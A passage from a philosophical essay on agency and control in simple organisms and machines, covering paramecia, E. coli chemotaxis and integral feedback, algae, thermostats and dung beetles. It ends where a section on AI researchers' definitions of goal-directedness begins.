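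Steward counts many nonhuman animals as agents, but not plants. A cow is not free to decide not to graze, but it settles where it wanders and how fast. Her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, counts spiders as agents too, and describes a hunt by the jumping spider *Portia*. After failing to lure another spider out of its web, *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock above the web, and swung in on a thread to eat its prey. Steward thinks that instinct gave *Portia* the goal and that the spider settled how to achieve it.

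Steward also excludes the paramecium, though with varying confidence. In *Animal Agency* (2009), she argues that it cannot be an agent because a few simple equations govern its movement, which leaves no role for "a paramecium-self". She is more cautious in her 2022 chapter, where she says that the paramecium has nothing left to settle if things like the temperature and acidity of the water determine all its motions. She doesn't think the boundary between agents and non-agents has to be sharp.

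The physiology supports this less well than Steward suggests. Water temperature may explain how often paramecia turn, but a particular cell's new course also depends on how far it has rolled, and its reaction to a tone depends on its training. This doesn't make the cell an agent by her standard, since a deterministic system can also be sensitive to its history, and if there is real chance in the turns, the cell may be no more an agent than radium is. But nobody has shown that a cow's path across a field was open until the cow took it, either. Steward relies on how natural it is to see cows in this way, and admits in the 2009 article that she has not shown that animals are agents.

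### Creatures that cannot stop

A creature may be unable to stop a kind of activity and still have some control over how it does it. A tuna must keep swimming to breathe, but it can turn left or right. Steward can treat the tuna like the cow. Frankfurt can count its swimming as guided if the fish itself corrects its course. Levy, whose version of the capacity view Hendrickx quotes, requires that the agent be able to stop and continue its movements *intentionally*. On that version, a creature without intentions never acts, even if it can stop.

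The toad can neither stop nor correct its tongue for about 30 milliseconds. If control requires intervening during a movement, or even just being able to, the toad doesn't control this part of its strike. A person who has jumped off a wall is in the same position until they land. It would be strange to say that the jumper stops acting in mid-air, and this is a reason to count preparation as control, as Kelley does.

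Burge doesn't require that an agent be able to stop, and he allows that the simplest agency may be "just reaction". But his paramecium does stop. It breaks off forward swimming when it hits something, and most of its cilia go still when it settles against a plant. It is disposed to stop even while nothing is in its way. If standby control is only a disposition of the organism, the paramecium has some, and is not a counterexample to the claim that action requires such control. But it seems unable to hold back. Once its voltage has risen far enough, the cilia reverse. Training can change which stimuli trigger the reversal, but that is different from being able to refrain on a particular occasion. There is no good evidence that the paramecium is an agent by Steward's standard.

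Frankfurt would also ask whether the readiness belongs to the cell or only to a mechanism inside it. We can tell the difference in human breathing because the person and the brain stem can compete for control of the same muscles. A diver, for example, can hold their breath until the reflex to breathe overrides them. We know of nothing in a paramecium that competes with the membrane voltage for control of the cilia, so we cannot use the test that separates active from ordinary breathing to tell whether the cell is swimming actively.

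## A bacterium in a chemical gradient: control of turning without control of direction

Even if nothing inside a single cell competes for control of its movement, we can still ask which features of that movement the cell controls. Biologists can answer this in unusual detail for *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. *E. coli* tends to end up where an attractive chemical, such as a nutrient, is more concentrated. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and the cell does it without steering towards the chemical.

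### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims with six to eight rigid filaments called flagella, which turn like corkscrews. According to the review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, when the flagella rotate counter-clockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they rotate clockwise, they fly apart and the cell tumbles, hardly moving from its place but turning to a new direction, in which it then swims.

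The review gives average durations of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble, and speeds of 20 to 60 micrometres per second, but individual studies vary a good deal. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, which followed 2,551 bacteria, found runs of about 0.64 seconds, tumbles of 0.19 seconds and an average speed of 40 micrometres per second. The first study to track the same strain in three dimensions, in 1972, reported a speed of only 14 micrometres per second. In *Cell morphology governs directional control in swimming bacteria*, normal-sized cells ran for 0.6 seconds at 16 micrometres per second and tumbled for 0.4 seconds. Differences in how the bacteria grew and what they swam in probably explain part of this variation. Some *E. coli* don't run and tumble at all. *Distinct chemotactic behavior in the original Escherichia coli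 K-12* (Kinosita, Ishida and colleagues, 2020) reports that this strain relies on swimming forwards and backwards instead.

If a tumble left the cell facing in a completely random direction, the average turn would be 90 degrees. The average was 68 degrees in the 1972 study and 57 in the later tracking study, so a cell seems to keep some of its old direction. The cells in *Cell morphology*, however, showed no such tendency on average. A bacterium also can't hold a straight course for long, because collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

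Many larger cells can compare the concentrations of a chemical at their two ends. *E. coli* instead responds to how the concentration changes as it swims. *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria* cites theoretical work suggesting that this is the better method for a swimmer of its size and speed. While the concentration of an attractant is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs up the gradient last longer.

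The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, either straight up the gradient or straight down it. Runs up last 1.2 seconds, runs down last 1.0 second, and a tumble of 0.1 seconds follows each. A run up covers 24 micrometres and a run down covers 20, so after one of each the cell has moved 4 micrometres up the gradient in 2.4 seconds. That is about 1.7 micrometres per second, a twelfth of the swimming speed, or a millimetre in ten minutes. Most real runs go at an angle to the gradient, and how much longer the upward runs last depends on the gradient.

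A cell's actual progress varies widely around the average gain. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* gives a diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast the cells spread out at random, of about 100 square micrometres per second. At that rate, random wandering typically carries a cell √(200t) micrometres up or down the gradient in t seconds. After one pair of runs this is about 22 micrometres, more than five times the average gain. The average gain matches the random movement only after about 70 seconds, when both are about 120 micrometres. Over a few seconds a cell is only slightly more likely to move up the gradient than down it, but after ten minutes it has very probably moved up.

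### Adaptation as integral feedback

*E. coli* adapts to the concentration of attractant around it. When the concentration rises and then stays high, the cell tumbles less at first, but returns to its old rate over the next few minutes. This lets it respond to further rises. If tumbling depended only on how much attractant was present, a cell in rich water would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise could make little difference.

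Tumbling depends on receptors at the cell's surface. Active receptors start a chemical signal that makes the flagella rotate clockwise, so more activity means more tumbling. An attractant lowers the activity. Methyl groups, small chemical tags that the cell attaches to its receptors, raise it again, but slowly. In a model that Barkai and Leibler published in 1997, one enzyme adds tags to all receptors alike, while another removes them only from active receptors. In simplified form, if R is the rate of adding, A the receptor activity and B the strength of removal, the number of tags m changes at the rate

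dm/dt = R − B × A = B × (A₀ − A), where A₀ = R/B.

A₀ is the set level of activity. Tags accumulate and raise the activity when it is below A₀, and they disappear when it is above. The number of tags stops changing only when activity equals A₀, so in constant surroundings the activity returns exactly to that level. Engineers call this integral feedback, because the number of tags reflects the gap between activity and A₀ added up, or integrated, over time.

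A simpler kind of feedback would leave an error. If a cruise control adds engine power only in proportion to how far the car is below the chosen speed, the car must stay a little too slow on a long hill to keep getting the extra power it needs. With integral feedback, the extra power keeps growing until the car is back at the chosen speed. This works only if the accumulated correction doesn't decay on its own. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* therefore describes circuits in which the rate of removing the correcting molecule does not depend on how much of it there is.

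Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the model in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1999) and found that adaptation stayed precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues then showed mathematically that the model contains integral feedback. They argue that any system that adapts this exactly and robustly needs some form of it.

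A cell can climb a gradient even though its tumbling always returns to the same rate, because the correction is slow. Suppose that each tag raises activity by one unit, and that the attractant lowers it at a steady rate r as the cell swims up the gradient. Activity settles where new tags offset this decline, at A = A₀ − r/B. It stays below the set level for as long as conditions keep improving, and the faster they improve, the rarer the tumbles. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the loop as a differentiator, a device that responds to rates of change, combined with a filter that smooths out rapid fluctuations. If the correction were instantaneous, the cell would tumble at the same rate whichever way it swam, and so would not climb the gradient.

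This feedback loop holds receptor activity at A₀, and it does so just as well in uniformly poor water as in uniformly rich water. Cells, however, tend to swim to where there is more attractant. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the bacterium's goal from the set level of its best-understood control system.

The set level does not give the cell an aim in Kelley's sense either. A₀ is only the ratio of two chemical rates, and nothing in the model represents it or subtracts the actual activity from it. The loop still corrects disturbances exactly as a device with a separate measuring part would, so an objection that there is no feedback control without a *measured* difference would be mostly about the word "measured".

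### Which parts of the trajectory the cell controls

The feedback loop through the methyl tags stays inside the cell. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out that a second loop runs through the cell's movement, because each reorientation affects what the receptors encounter next. Neither loop corrects the cell's direction. Whether the cell controls a feature of its swimming, and in what sense, depends on the feature.

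| Feature | What it depends on | Control by the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor activity | The balance between adding and removing tags | Feedback control towards a set level |
| How often the cell tumbles | Receptor activity | Feedback control, by way of the activity |
| The moment of a particular tumble | Chance, with odds that depend on the activity | Influence |
| Direction after a tumble | Chance and, in some studies, the old direction | None in relation to the gradient, on the standard account |
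| Veering during a run | Collisions with water molecules | No correction |
| Net movement over several minutes | Longer runs up the gradient | Influence, more reliable over longer times |

Whether the bacterium controls its trajectory depends on what "trajectory" means. The cell mostly doesn't control the particular path it takes, but it has considerable influence over its general drift towards the attractant, because it ends runs away from the attractant sooner than runs towards it. It controls when it turns only in the sense that it regulates the probability of a tumble. Without a stimulus, that probability is practically the same however long ago the last tumble was, as with the decay of a radium atom, but unlike the atom's, it changes with what the cell has recently encountered.

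A pill-bug walking towards a lamp illustrates control of direction. In a simple model from Staddon's *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, the animal turns towards the brighter side at a speed proportional to the difference in light between its two eyes. When it faces the lamp, the difference is zero and it stops turning. In other species that orient this way, an animal blind in one eye circles under an overhead light because no turn can remove the difference. One with damaged legs turns more slowly but still ends up facing the right way. *E. coli*, by contrast, has no quantity that shrinks to zero as it comes to face the attractant.

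This contrast may be too sharp. *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism* predicts that bacteria have another way of navigating besides changing how often they tumble. If, for example, a cell turned through smaller angles when it had been moving up the gradient, its new direction would depend slightly on the gradient. The cell would then have some influence over where it turned, but it would still not be correcting its course towards the attractant.

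Cummins, in *Phenomenal Worlds and Nervous System Activity*, has another reason for doubting that chemotaxis is perceptually guided action. The gradient affects how the cell moves, but the cell encounters the gradient only by moving, so neither perception nor action comes first. This reason seems inadequate, because a cyclist's steering also changes what the cyclist sees, and the cyclist still guides the bicycle. A better reason for doubt is that the cell does not correct its direction, but this counts only against the claim that the cell guides its direction.

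### Adaptive agents without cognition

Several philosophers count bacteria as agents. Their accounts all build some control into agency, but none of them requires control of direction.

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, traces the apparent choice between treating bacteria as machines and treating them as thinkers to a "Cartesian" assumption that agency presupposes cognition. Without that assumption, bacteria can be adaptive agents but not cognitive ones, and agency can come in degrees. A conference abstract that sets out the same view, in the programme of ISHPSSB (2013), goes further and denies that agency has necessary and sufficient conditions. It describes agency as a robust pattern in how a goal-directed system deals with the opportunities around it.

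This view requires only weak control. An agent must respond *reliably* to what its surroundings offer, which takes influence and some robustness but no particular mechanism. Chemotaxis easily meets this requirement. It less clearly supports Fulda's claim that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines, since integral feedback is a standard technique for building machines. Fulda also draws on research into how cells "decide" between different ways of living, and the claim probably has to rest on this wider range of responses. Because the account has no necessary conditions, it also gives a sceptic little reason to put bacteria at the low end of the scale of agents rather than just below it.

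### Regulating the exchange with the surroundings

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde state necessary and sufficient conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and act according to norms of its own.

A bacterium meets the individuality condition because its chemical processes sustain one another and produce the membrane that encloses them. A desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The bacterium's norms come from the same processes as its individuality. Because these processes would run down if conditions became bad enough, some conditions are good for the bacterium and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. These norms resemble Burge's natural norms, but Barandiaran and colleagues derive them from how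 the organism keeps itself going rather than from survival until mating.

They have the most trouble explaining what makes an organism the source of its activity. Supplying the energy can't be what does so, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole fall, and gravity dominates both movements.

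Their solution is that an agent *modulates* its coupling with the environment, meaning that it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. They express this with three equations. Two describe how the organism's state, S, and the environment's state, E, change under a set of conditions Q, and both changes depend on S and E. The third, Δp = H(S), holds only for a limited time and describes how the organism's state changes some of those conditions, p. A diver, for instance, goes from standing on rock to free fall by pushing off with her legs. In a bacterium, p could be the direction in which the flagella rotate. The relation is asymmetrical because the environment doesn't usually change the conditions in this way.

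Modulation becomes *regulation* when it serves the organism's norms. Barandiaran and colleagues use this to sort some difficult cases:

- A cell into which water seeps by osmosis may benefit, but isn't the source of what happens.
- A kitten that its mother warms is in the same position, because the mother does the regulating.
- A person with a tremor from Parkinson's disease is the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm of the person's.
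- A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets every condition, so it is an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues build control into their definition of agency. They say that an agent's interaction with its environment must compensate for deviations from a norm, and that both the norm and the compensation must come from within the agent, which is close to feedback control. But they don't require continual intervention. An organism need only modulate its coupling with the environment at certain times, and in extreme cases it need only be able to halt that coupling, which is standby control. Frankfurt's coasting driver and a person in mid-jump can both satisfy that part of the definition.

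The definition has difficulty with ordinary breathing. A breathing person is an individual, and breathing keeps the person alive by regulating the exchange of gases with the air. To exclude it, Barandiaran and colleagues would have to say that the brain stem, rather than the person, does the regulating. They do hold that an isolated local mechanism must not drive an agent, and they add in a footnote that regulation must not come from a subsystem acting as a central controller. They think a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole constrains the organism as if from outside.

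This is almost the reverse of Burge's requirement that action come from central capacities, and of Buehler's conjecture about central structures. It also makes *E. coli* a difficult case. In the simple model of adaptation, the set level depends only on two enzymes, so the circuit would work the same way whether the cell was starving or well fed. That makes it look like a subsystem with a fixed norm. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that their example is *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis, where the state of the whole cell does affect the circuit. Whether a given bacterium acts when it swims then depends on how much its metabolism alters its tumbling, which biologists can measure.

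Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the conditions mentions life, and uses them to ask whether groups of people can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues regard being alive as sufficient for agency in suitable circumstances, but not as necessary.

### Moving to the best overall place

Pollon calls movement towards the best overall place "Utopic Behavior" and takes it to be the basic form of agency. The name is a pun on "good place" and "no place", because conditions change so much that the organism never finds a place that stays best.

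A single cell can have the feedback control of direction that *E. coli* lacks. Part of the evidence comes from *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled alga that needs light, though too much can damage it. It has two flagella and an eyespot on one side. It rolls about twice a second as it swims, so the eyespot scans its surroundings. Light on the eyespot weakens the stroke of the nearer flagellum, which turns the cell towards the light, and the turn is sharpest when the light strikes at a right angle. When the eyespot faces away again, the cell turns part of the way back. These turns balance out only once the cell is heading along the beam.

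A sudden bright flash makes the alga swim backwards for about 0.6 seconds, and a stronger one also makes it turn away. Its response depends on how long it has been in the light, and a brightness that repels an alga used to the dark can attract one used to the light. Pollon uses this variation to argue against Kim Sterelny's proposal that agency began with systems that produce one fixed response to one feature of the world. Chemicals from predators also strengthen the alga's movement towards light, and similar algae respond to temperature, oxygen and acidity.

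The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, a crustacean at most three millimetres long, has even more to balance. It rises by hopping and sinks when it stops. Near the surface it finds warmth and food, but also ultraviolet light and, for some weeks of the year, young fish that hunt by sight. The deeper water is cold and contains midge larvae that eat water fleas. *Daphnia* responds to the colour and brightness of light, to ultraviolet, to temperature, and to chemical traces of food and of both predators. It settles at a depth that reduces the dangers without eliminating any of them, and when starving, it stays nearer the surface despite the fish.

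These findings are good evidence that very simple organisms balance several needs through one kind of movement. Pollon notes that researchers have reported similar results for bacteria such as *E. coli*. A bacterium can do this without steering, because different influences can all change how often it tumbles. In nature the difference may not be visible, because moving water keeps interrupting the alga's turns. Pollon says that its path there looks like a random walk that drifts towards the light.

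On this account, the control that matters is over where the organism is, and it can be as loose as a bacterium's. It is less clear how much of that control must come from the organism's senses. In the dark, *Chlamydomonas* swims upwards, which usually brings it closer to where light will be, but it does so because the shape of its body keeps it pointing up, not because it senses gravity and adjusts its course. If reaching a better place under one's own power is enough for action, the cell is acting. If the senses must guide the movement, as Pollon's descriptions usually suggest, it isn't, although the same cell does act once there is light to guide it.

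Pollon thinks that nearly all organisms balance needs, so balancing needs can't by itself distinguish action from other behaviour. For Pollon, the distinguishing feature is moving *around* the environment instead of only moving one's parts. A tree in poisoned soil can shed its leaves but can't move away, whereas a swimming cell can. This criterion explains why locomotion is so useful, but it fits human action less well. Someone typing at a desk is acting without going anywhere. Pollon replies that typing involves moving the hands and body into good positions relative to the keyboard. But a plant that turns its leaves to the sun also moves its parts into good positions. Pollon could say that the typist, unlike the plant, can get up and leave, but then typing would count as an action because of an ability the typist isn't using.

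## A thermostat and a dung beetle: goal-directed behaviour and where its direction comes from

A household thermostat goes nowhere, so it has no chance of being an agent in Pollon's sense. But it does have feedback control, which makes it a good test of whether control is enough for agency. If its owner sets it to 20 degrees Celsius, a simple thermostat works like this:

1. A sensor warms and cools with the air in the room.
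2. When the sensor falls to 19.5 degrees, a switch closes and the boiler starts.
3. When the sensor reaches 20.5 degrees, the switch opens and the boiler stops. The gap between the two temperatures keeps the boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds.

How well this works depends on the weather and the boiler. Suppose that the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between its own temperature, T, and the temperature outside, T_out:

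dT/dt = −0.2 × (T − T_out) + 6u

Here u is 1 while the boiler runs and 0 while it is off, time is in hours, and the numbers are invented. When it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees cools by 3 degrees an hour with the boiler off and warms by 3 degrees an hour with it on, so the boiler runs half the time. If the outside temperature drops to −1, the boiler runs 70 per cent of the time. The room stays close to 20 degrees, although the thermostat has no information about the weather. At −15 outside, the boiler runs constantly, but the room settles at 15 degrees.

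### Predicting a thermostat by its beliefs

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, judges whether something has beliefs and desires by how well we can predict its behaviour on the assumption that it does. He distinguishes three stances we can take to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, we work out what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs.

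The intentional stance predicts that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. It also works on clams and even lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If any successful prediction were enough to make something a believer, lightning would be one too, so it matters that Dennett requires behaviour to be "voluminously" predictable. The stance yields an enormous range of predictions about people that we could hardly make otherwise, but only one about a thermostat, and anyone who knows what thermostats are for can make that one from the design stance.

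Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this difference into a rule. He argues that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and often these episodes share only that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Bennett contrasts this with an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we learn nothing more by adding that the animal wants food. The thermostat fails Bennett's test for the same reason, not because it is a machine. A heating system that could also close the blinds, shut a window or phone for a repair, whichever would help, would come closer to passing.

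The paramecium also does poorly by this rule, because touch, heat and many chemicals all trigger the same avoiding reaction. So Bennett's rule gives a good reason to deny that a thermostat thinks, but it can't show that the thermostat isn't a primitive agent in Burge's sense.

### Whose norm the set temperature is

A more direct objection is that the set temperature is a norm for the owner, not the thermostat. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, draws on an old distinction between two kinds of purpose. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, whereas an organism is directed towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who applied the word "purpose" to both machines and animals, overlooked that a goal must originate in the agent that has it. If the owner turns the dial down to 5 degrees in January and goes to bed,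 the cold night is bad for the owner but not for the thermostat. The thermostat also fails to meet the requirement of Barandiaran and colleagues that an agent follow norms of its own.

Something can still act, though, when somebody else chose its goal. A taxi driver acts in driving to the destination the passenger chose. The difference seems to be that the driver adopts the destination, for reasons such as earning a living, while a thermostat can neither adopt nor refuse a setting.

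Dennett accepts part of the objection. According to Bennett, he thinks a machine's "desires" depend on what its owners want it for, but he also thinks an animal's desires depend on what evolution selected its features for, so the animal's goals are no more original to it than the thermostat's. Bennett replies that people attributed desires to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution, and that what counts is how an animal would behave in various surroundings. I find this convincing about desires, but it weakens the objection about ownership. If an animal's history is irrelevant to whether it has goals, the thermostat's history seems irrelevant too, and only the simplicity of its behaviour would rule out its having goals.

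In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) accept that a home thermostat is an agent, though of the lowest grade, a conclusion most people want to avoid. They define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and they hold that a goal exists wherever the tools of control theory or behavioural science help us to predict and control a system, which is close to Dennett's criterion. On this usage, feedback control is enough for agency almost by definition. Anyone who wants "agent" to distinguish things that do something from things in which something merely happens will need more than feedback. Even feedback combined with a norm of the system's own is not enough for action, as shivering shows.

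### A beetle under the sky

A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it. It walks off in a straight line and keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. Babcock and McShea use the beetle to explain field theory, their general account of goal-directedness.

They follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in identifying goal-directed behaviour by two features, persistence and plasticity, neither of which requires a mind or even a living thing. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, as when the beetle goes round a stone and then resumes its line. Plasticity is the tendency to find that course from many starting points, as when the beetle gets away from the pile whichever side it starts on.

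Babcock and McShea argue that the direction of such behaviour has to come from something larger that surrounds the beetle wherever it wanders. A map in the beetle's brain would mislead it whenever the ground differed from the map, and a fixed series of leg movements would fail at the first bump. They call any such surrounding structure a field, and the beetle's field is the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea extend the idea to embryos, where chemical gradients spread over many cells and guide a straying cell back on course.

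The experiment is good evidence that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light gives it its goal. The pattern overhead is the same whichever side the pile is on, and a beetle could use it equally well to walk *towards* the pile, though Babcock and McShea write as if the light indicated where the pile is. The sky helps the beetle hold a bearing, but the beetle's brain apparently stores a "celestial snapshot" to compare with the sky, and something in the beetle makes it leave. Babcock and McShea grant that these mechanisms are necessary and that we can't tell from the field alone whether a given thing will behave in a goal-directed way in it. Levin and Resnik similarly think fields help explain goal-directedness but aren't enough, because we also need to know how cells or organisms use them.

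### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl also shows persistence and plasticity. It reaches the bottom from wherever we let go of it, and if we push it aside, it comes back. The likeness to a heating system is more than superficial. If the bowl is full of thick oil, the ball's distance x from the lowest point shrinks roughly according to

dx/dt = −c × x

where c depends on the oil and the shape of the bowl. Now replace the on-off thermostat with one that adjusts the heat in proportion to how far the room is below the chosen temperature. The gap between the room's temperature and the value at which it settles shrinks according to an equation of exactly the same form. Both systems also have limits, since a hard enough push sends the ball over the rim and a cold enough night defeats the boiler. Someone who saw only the two graphs could not tell which was which.

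Babcock and McShea would presumably count the ball in the bowl as goal-directed. They consider a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed because gravity directs it to the bottom, and gravity and the bowl direct the ball in the same way. Their view is consistent, but it makes goal-directedness so common that calling something goal-directed tells us little about it.

Levin and Resnik want to exclude such things. They say that a thermostat has persistence and plasticity and that a chunk of granite has neither, but a granite marble in a bowl has both. They would do better to rely on their claims that agents spend energy to reach their goals, and that any significant agent takes measurements, compares them with a set point and reduces the error. The marble does none of this, and only loses the energy someone gave it by lifting it up the side of the bowl.

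The heating system also differs from the ball in that the part that corrects is separate from what it corrects. We can turn the dial to change the temperature at which the room settles without altering the walls or the weather, or cut a wire and leave the room losing heat as before. The ball has no such part. The slope it climbs when we push it also brings it back, so we must tilt or reshape the bowl to move its resting place. *E. coli* is like the heating system in this respect, because a change in one of its enzymes shifts the level to which its receptors return. So the ball is excluded because it has no feedback control, not because it lacks persistence or plasticity.

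Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a stricter test for biological systems, which is whether the thing could keep itself going and reproduce if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. A bacterium could, as could most whole organisms and many insect colonies, but a heart could not, because a surgeon would have to connect it correctly. Only things that pass are candidates for having goals. Bourrat and Barron don't apply the test to machines, but it would exclude both the ball and the thermostat, which matches most people's judgement about agency better than persistence and plasticity do. It works less well as an account of goal-directed *behaviour*, because it concerns what a thing is rather than how it behaves, so even a sleeping beetle passes.

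### Direction from inside

Babcock and McShea hold that goal-directedness is not enough for agency. In their example, a rip current carries one swimmer out to sea, while another swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move steadily away from the shore, but the current directs the first swimmer, whereas the second swimmer's own wants direct the muscles. On their view, a thing is an agent to the extent that the larger structures directing its parts are inside it. Agency therefore increases with the number of nested levels at which this direction occurs. A rock has practically none, a bacterium has a little because it controls its flagella, and a beetle has much more.

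Here, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B, a sense of "control" that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. This kind of reliable influence doesn't require feedback, an aim or the ability to intervene. Babcock and McShea also distinguish it from mere causation. Someone who throws dice causes them to land as they do, but nothing in the thrower controls which numbers come up.

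So weak a sense of control has surprising consequences. A hurricane has a little agency because its rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is then directing where it goes. A beetle likewise has more agency when its eyes are covered and it loses its way. Babcock and McShea embrace this result and say that agency means "doing what you want, not what you should".

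This can't be right if agency has much to do with what an agent can bring about. A sailor whose compass fails in fog takes less direction from outside but has no more control over the ship. The covered beetle moves its legs no better than before, and it has lost the feedback control that kept it on course. Babcock and McShea treat the share of influence that comes from within as a measure of agency, but that share has risen here simply because the beetle has lost a source of information it was using.

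Babcock and McShea's theory does not clearly classify the thermostat. If the system is only the box on the wall, the air around it directs the switch, and the box has hardly any internal structure that could direct anything. If the system is the whole heated house, the air is inside it, and the house directs its own boiler. Babcock and McShea admit that everything changes at the boundary of the individual and that this boundary can be hard to find. Biology often settles where an organism's boundary lies, but the boundary of a heating system seems to depend on what we are interested in.

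Burge also separates agency from represented goals, but he would exclude hurricanes and thermostats because they have no biological needs for their behaviour to serve. He also excludes growth and digestion, whereas Babcock and McShea count the systems that direct a beetle's growth and regulate its internal state as additions to its agency. Their theory measures how much of an organism's direction comes from inside it. By that measure a shivering animal is largely self-directed, but the theory doesn't distinguish an organism's actions from the other processes within it.

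### Whether evolved feedback leaves agency with nothing to explain

Some biologists think all these attempts to define agency in simple organisms are a mistake. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise the idea that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

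They argue that two familiar kinds of explanation are enough. Feedback mechanisms at many scales explain how an organism reaches a useful result despite disturbances, and natural selection explains why it has mechanisms that tend towards useful results. When a wound heals, for instance, biologists can trace the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Saying that the organism heals because it is an agent with the goal of healing adds no predictions and doesn't help to explain why some wounds fail to heal. It is also circular if our only evidence for the goal is the behaviour we want to explain. Persistence and plasticity aren't enough to show that there is a goal, because animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and nobody takes death to be their goal.

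DiFrisco and Gawne also respond to the idea that in an agent the whole directs the parts. In a nerve cell, as in a paramecium, the voltage of the whole cell influences its parts, but this is an ordinary mechanism that experimenters can study by changing one thing at a time. Nobody can change a whole organism without changing any of its parts, so nobody can test in this way whether the whole causes something. DiFrisco and Gawne would reserve the word "agency" for humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems.

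The best reply is that agency was never meant to compete with these explanations. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball compares it to photosynthesis, which is real even though we can describe it as light absorption, electron transfer and the splitting of water. Ball argues that agency is likewise something that evolved feedback mechanisms produce. Organisms came to have goals through selection, and the goals are no less real for that. Selection also leaves a great deal unexplained. We can't tell from the fact that foxes evolved to chase hares whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), where she says that the agency she has in mind results from physical processes and involves no conscious desire.

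Ball's reply succeeds against the argument that agency isn't real because mechanisms explain it. It is less successful against the complaint that the concept of agency adds nothing to biology. Biologists know what a cell must do to count as photosynthesising, but they have no agreed test for agency, and Ball treats a general theory of it as still to be developed. The philosopher Samir Okasha tells Quanta Magazine that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to vary its behaviour with circumstances.

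Levin and Resnik claim that thinking in terms of goals has already led to discoveries. Their examples include experiments in which a 24-hour stimulus led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. They argue that researchers found such effects by treating groups of cells as problem-solvers, and that knowing the molecules had not been enough. If so, goal talk is a useful source of hypotheses. Bourrat and Barron agree that it can be, but warn that it can also mislead, as when biologists believed that worker bees serve their queen and overlooked how far the workers control her. A large result from a small instruction also doesn't show that the cells are agents in any demanding sense, since a small turn of a thermostat's dial can keep a house warm all winter.

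This criticism is less damaging to Burge than to many defenders of biological agency. He claims only that a paramecium's swimming is something the cell does, and a complete account of the channels and cilia would not contradict that. He doesn't say that the paramecium turns *because* it is an agent, or that mechanisms can't explain its agency. But DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask what we learn by calling the swimming an action, once we know how it works and why it evolved. To answer them, Burge would have to rely on his disputed comparison with swimming fish.

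## A simulated mouse in a corridor: definitions that tie goals to influence

Biologists have no agreed test for agency, but AI researchers have proposed several that are precise enough to compute. They want to know when a program is pursuing a goal, because a program that competently pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous. A common example is a simulated mouse that starts in the middle of a short corridor, can step left or right, and may find cheese at one end.

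The control in these proposals is only influence, so the mouse need not correct its course or represent the cheese. But they tie goals to influence in different ways, and they have different implications for simple creatures.

### Changing how the corridor works

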